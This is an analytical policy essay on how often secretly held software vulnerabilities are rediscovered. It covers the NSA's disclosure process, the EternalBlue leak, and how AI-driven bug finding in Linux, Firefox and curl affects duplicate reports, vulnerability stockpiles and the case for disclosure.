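An agency can also lose a flaw to theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Its release of April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the attack hit machines whose owners had not installed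 it. Russia's interior ministry was among the victims, which shows that this flaw, at least, was in code that rival countries shared. When the White House published the VEP charter that November, The Washington Times (2017) linked the decision to concern about losing such tools.

A stockpile usually loses flaws to rediscovery a few at a time, but a leak can expose all of them at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals and publishes all 100 flaws in the earlier example. The stockpile would then lose an average of five flaws a year to leaks, nearly as many as it would lose to rediscovery at RAND's lower rate. Each leaked flaw is also likely to do more harm, because a leak gives attackers finished exploits, as happened with EternalBlue, while someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to build one. Clary acknowledged that RAND's figures had no bearing on theft.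 The risk of leaks therefore strengthens Herr's case for a smaller stockpile, whether or not his rediscovery rates are right.

The Shadow Brokers release also gave rare evidence of how often outsiders find vulnerabilities the NSA holds. It contained five serious vulnerabilities by Herr and colleagues' count, and the vendor had already patched one of them after someone found it in use. That makes a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues advised scepticism because nobody outside the agency knew what share of its holdings had leaked or whether the leaked vulnerabilities were typical. Even if the five were a random sample, one in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The figure also doesn't cover a fixed period, so it can't be compared with RAND's yearly rates.

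### The official record

US officials have said that the VEP discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews, but for years they gave no totals. The first totals became public in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had reconsidered after earlier reviews. The number that vendors later patched is unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

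The one-page appendix omits how many flaws the board reviewed and how many it kept, so nobody can use it to check the 90 percent claim. If the claim held for new submissions that year, the 29 disclosures would imply that the board kept about three, and the ten older flaws would equal roughly three years of retained flaws at that rate. The government has not explained why it disclosed the older flaws. If it did so because it had caught others using them, that would be direct evidence of the overlap that RAND and the Belfer Center could only estimate.

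Zero Day reports that some flaws never reach the board because the VEP exempts vulnerabilities that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement or that foreign governments share under similar terms. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption can therefore cover flaws that other buyers already have, even if no one has rediscovered them.

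Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

An executive order of June 2026 created a separate body to coordinate AI searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the director of the NSA among the body's members, alongside the officials who defend civilian networks. The body's tasks include finding, confirming and fixing flaws, but not deciding which ones to keep secret.

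Healey and Daniel (September 2026) called for changes to the VEP itself in *After the Flood*, because they expect AI to find many new vulnerabilities. The cryptographer Matthew Green has warned that governments may instead run short of exploits if software makers use AI to find and patch flaws continuously (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Both predictions could be right, since a surge in discoveries could reduce the supply of exploits. In either case, someone else is more likely to find a flaw that an agency keeps secret, so p rises, and V falls because the agency has less time to use the flaw. The VEP also governs only flaws that the government knows about, so it doesn't cover any unfixed flaws that AI laboratories hold privately.

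## What changes when AI systems search for vulnerabilities

When RAND and the Belfer Center measured rediscovery, people did most of the searching, with help from fuzzers. In 2026 AI models have found large numbers of real flaws in heavily used software, and some of its maintainers have complained of a surge in duplicate reports. There is now far more searching, and many searchers use the same few models. Either change could raise the rediscovery rate, but the two have different implications for how many flaws exist.

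### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, run a private mailing list for security reports. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on 3 April, one of the maintainers, Willy Tarreau, said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week over the following year, but the increase was all "AI slop". Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that it now got duplicates every day, from different people using possibly slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before.

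Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, wrote on 30 April that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h 2026). In the same discussion, one participant argued that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so a flaw found that way should count as already public. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" and blamed people using the same tools. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Under the new rule, described in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, people must treat such flaws as public and report them directly to the relevant developers.

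These statements don't give a rediscovery rate, but a rough calculation helps interpret them. Suppose the list gets seven reports a day, or 49 a week, and one report a day repeats something from the previous week. Each report then has a one-in-seven chance of matching one of the last 49. If every flaw were equally likely to be found, the pool would contain about 49 × 7 = 343 flaws. With the same pool and only 2.5 reports a week, a report would repeat one from the previous week about once a year. The growth in reports could therefore make rare duplicates a daily event, even if searchers had not become more alike.

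But the kernel has far more than 343 flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, reports that a single automated run costing $1.2 million confirmed 948 vulnerabilities that let someone with limited access to a Linux machine gain greater control of it. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for those 948, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Even if some of these flaws entered the code after the spring, the people who reported duplicates were probably concentrating on a small share of the kernel's many flaws.

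Different parties may have found the same flaws because they used the same models, or because those flaws were the easiest to find. The same-day reports point towards shared models, because a new model gives many people the same new ability at once. If the flaws had always been easy to find, there would be little reason for people to report them on the same day.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI's model found. If others had found all of those independently, the rediscovery rate would be about 33 percent, higher than the Belfer Center found for any of its four projects. However, the discussions might have helped the model find the flaws, and the figure doesn't cover a fixed period.

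### Searching the same code again

If flaws are sparse, repeated searches of the same program should find fewer and fewer. Firefox, which Mozilla makes, offers a partial test because several AI models have searched it in turn. The figures below come from Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's announcement.

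| Announced | Model | New flaws found in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 22 security flaws |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 271, including 180 of high severity |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 81 of high severity |

The first search left most of the findable flaws in place. But the rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the model's improvement, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system to run many searches in parallel, each on a single file. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. It fixed 423 in April, 41 of which outsiders had reported.

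Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit such a flaw, and one flaw alone is seldom enough to take over the browser. SecurityWeek had inferred that many of the 271 were minor because only three entries in the public catalogue credited Claude, but Mozilla later explained that it groups the flaws its own staff find under a few entries.

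Two of the bugs that Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old. If RAND's hazard of 0.145 per year applied from the day a flaw entered the code, about one flaw in nine would still be unfound after 15 years and one in 18 after 20 years. Mozilla also chose its examples from a much larger set, so finding two this old is less surprising than it sounds.

GPT-6 Cyber came out seven months after Mythos Preview but found fewer than half as many new high-severity flaws. There may have been fewer flaws left to find, or the search may have been smaller. Firefox had also moved from version 150 to 159, so some of the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found may have been in new code. Version 159 still contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That is more than five times the usual monthly number in 2025.

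Signs of depletion are clearer in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The maintainers may already have used those tools to find and fix the flaws that Mythos Preview would have found, or the remaining flaws may have been too hard for it. Either way, curl's flaws were sparse for anyone relying on that model.

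Epoch AI also found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to use it. Some of the rise may reflect spending rather than a better model. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, searchers using different models may also find many of the same flaws, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a whole program.

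The kernel results give the opposite impression from curl's. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 kernel flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same research software, built them for 166. Switching models therefore gave a user nearly six times as many usable flaws. Part of that increase probably came from greater skill at building exploits. Epoch AI considers that skill a clearer advance in Mythos Preview than the ability to find flaws.

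### What more computing power buys

Research on fuzzing helps explain how duplicates can be common while new flaws keep turning up. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines running the same fuzzer, they could find all the known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same period could require doubling the number of machines again.

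Suppose one machine needs an average of one day to find the easiest flaw in a program, two days to find the next, four for the one after that, and so on without end. A party with 1,024 machines would find about 11 flaws in a day. A second party with the same fuzzer and as many machines would also find about 11, and on average about ten of them would be flaws the first party found. Doubling to 2,048 machines would add only one more flaw. The rediscovery rate in this example is about 90 percent, even though the supply of flaws is infinite.

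Böhme and Falk's result applies when the number of machines grows but the fuzzer stays the same. A better tool can make hard-to-find flaws easy to find, so the computing power required to find new flaws need not keep rising exponentially from one AI model to the next.

### More searching and more similar searching

More searching raises the hazard for flaws that an agency or company keeps secret. RAND's survival curve implied a hazard of 0.145 a year. If a tenfold increase in effort raised it tenfold, to 1.45, the share of a stockpile that others would find within a year would be

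1 − e^(−1.45) ≈ 0.77.

If the rate of discovery rose tenfold, others would find 77 percent of a stockpile within a year instead of 13.5 percent, and an exploit would last about eight months on average instead of nearly seven years. These numbers are illustrative and should not be read as a forecast. Böhme and Falk's finding supports a proportional increase only for flaws that the searchers' tools can already find. If the rate rose tenfold for half the stockpile and stayed the same for the other half, others would find about 45 percent of the whole stockpile within a year.

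Sharing a model can raise the rediscovery rate without any extra searching. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally findable flaws, two teams that each find 100 have one in common on average. If both teams instead use the same model, which can find only 200 of the flaws, and each again finds 100, they will have about 50 in common. The rediscovery rate rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, although the program still has 10,000 flaws. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 200 (100 × 100 / 50), the number of flaws the model can find.

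This kind of overlap helps defenders. If the software's maker fixes all 200 flaws, an attacker who relies on the same model will find none of the 9,800 that remain. The protection lasts until the attacker gets a model that can find some of them.

An experiment could separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of searching more by holding the amount of searching constant. Several teams would search the same version of a program, some with the same model and some with different ones, and then compare equally long lists of the flaws they found. If teams with the same model overlapped more than the others, the shared model would be responsible for the extra overlap. If they overlapped no more, the recent rise in duplicates would probably be due to the volume of searching or to some flaws being easy for everyone to find.

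Researchers could also track flaws that people found without AI. If AI has made flaws in general more likely to be found in a given period, outsiders should now be finding these flaws sooner too. If AI users are merely searching in similar ways, most of the extra duplicates should be among flaws that AI found. One way to check would be to repeat RAND's study with exploits that predate capable AI models. To learn whether the flaws are running out, a software maker could fix everything one model finds, run that model again on the same code, and then try a newer one.

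Anthropic and OpenAI may have independently found the same weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), they reported that researchers at each company "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, but they didn't say that the weaknesses were the same. The companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates. If the weaknesses are the same, a shared model is unlikely to be the reason, because each company was testing its own.

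The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and did not come from a code change. The companies are acting as if others could find similar weaknesses. They point out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. They had planned to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027.

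### Whether defenders can use up the flaws

In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the browser's defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all". As far as Mozilla had seen, an elite human researcher could have found every bug the AI did. This suggests that AI was working through the existing supply of bugs faster, not revealing a new kind of flaw. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not yet found all the bugs, but the curl result shows that a well-maintained program can reach a point where a strong new model finds almost nothing.

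AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* disagrees about how close that point is. It accepts that the number of flaws is finite but argues that the industry is far from exhausting them, because each better model can find flaws that its predecessors could not. It notes that years of fuzzing did not find all the flaws in OpenSSL, and that exploit brokers keep raising their prices despite better tools. The jump from 166 to 948 kernel exploits supports the argument about better models. The prices are weaker evidence, since they would also rise if usable flaws in well-maintained software were becoming scarce.

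A finite supply of flaws can last indefinitely if developers keep adding to it. Suppose they add 20 flaws a month and searchers find and fix 10 percent of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 200, where fixes match additions. If searchers double their share to 20 percent, the total falls to 100, but if developers also add 40 a month, it returns to 200. AI could increase both the share fixed and the number added, since people also use it to write code. Mozilla plans to have AI scan code changes as developers add them, which could catch many flaws before release. Design changes can also remove many flaws at once. When Mozilla reviewed the AI's searches, it saw the AI repeatedly try a type of attack that an earlier redesign had blocked.

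Others worry that attackers will benefit before the repairs are done. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August 2026 of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. One reason is that fixes take time to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. With $1,000 of computing, the model could produce a working attack on Firefox, and it succeeded against six recent releases. Such attackers don't have to rediscover a flaw, because the published fix reveals it. Finding and fixing more flaws therefore gives them more flaws to exploit until users install the updates.

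In Rescorla's terms, AI raises C_pub, the harm from attacks after a flaw and its fix are published, but it can also raise p_r, the probability of rediscovery. If p_r is 13.5 percent over a year, disclosure passes his test only when secret attacks would do more than 6.4 times as much harm as attacks after publication. At the illustrative 77 percent, that threshold falls to about 0.3 times. If rediscovery had sped up that much, disclosure would be much easier to justify than before, even if AI also doubled C_pub.

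How much AI helps defenders also depends on whether they have enough people to fix the flaws it finds. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while many open-source projects have only a few maintainers. Kernel maintainers already spend much of their time forwarding reports and telling people that someone fixed the bug weeks ago. A small project could receive as many correct reports and take months to act on them, during which anyone with the same model could find the unfixed flaws.
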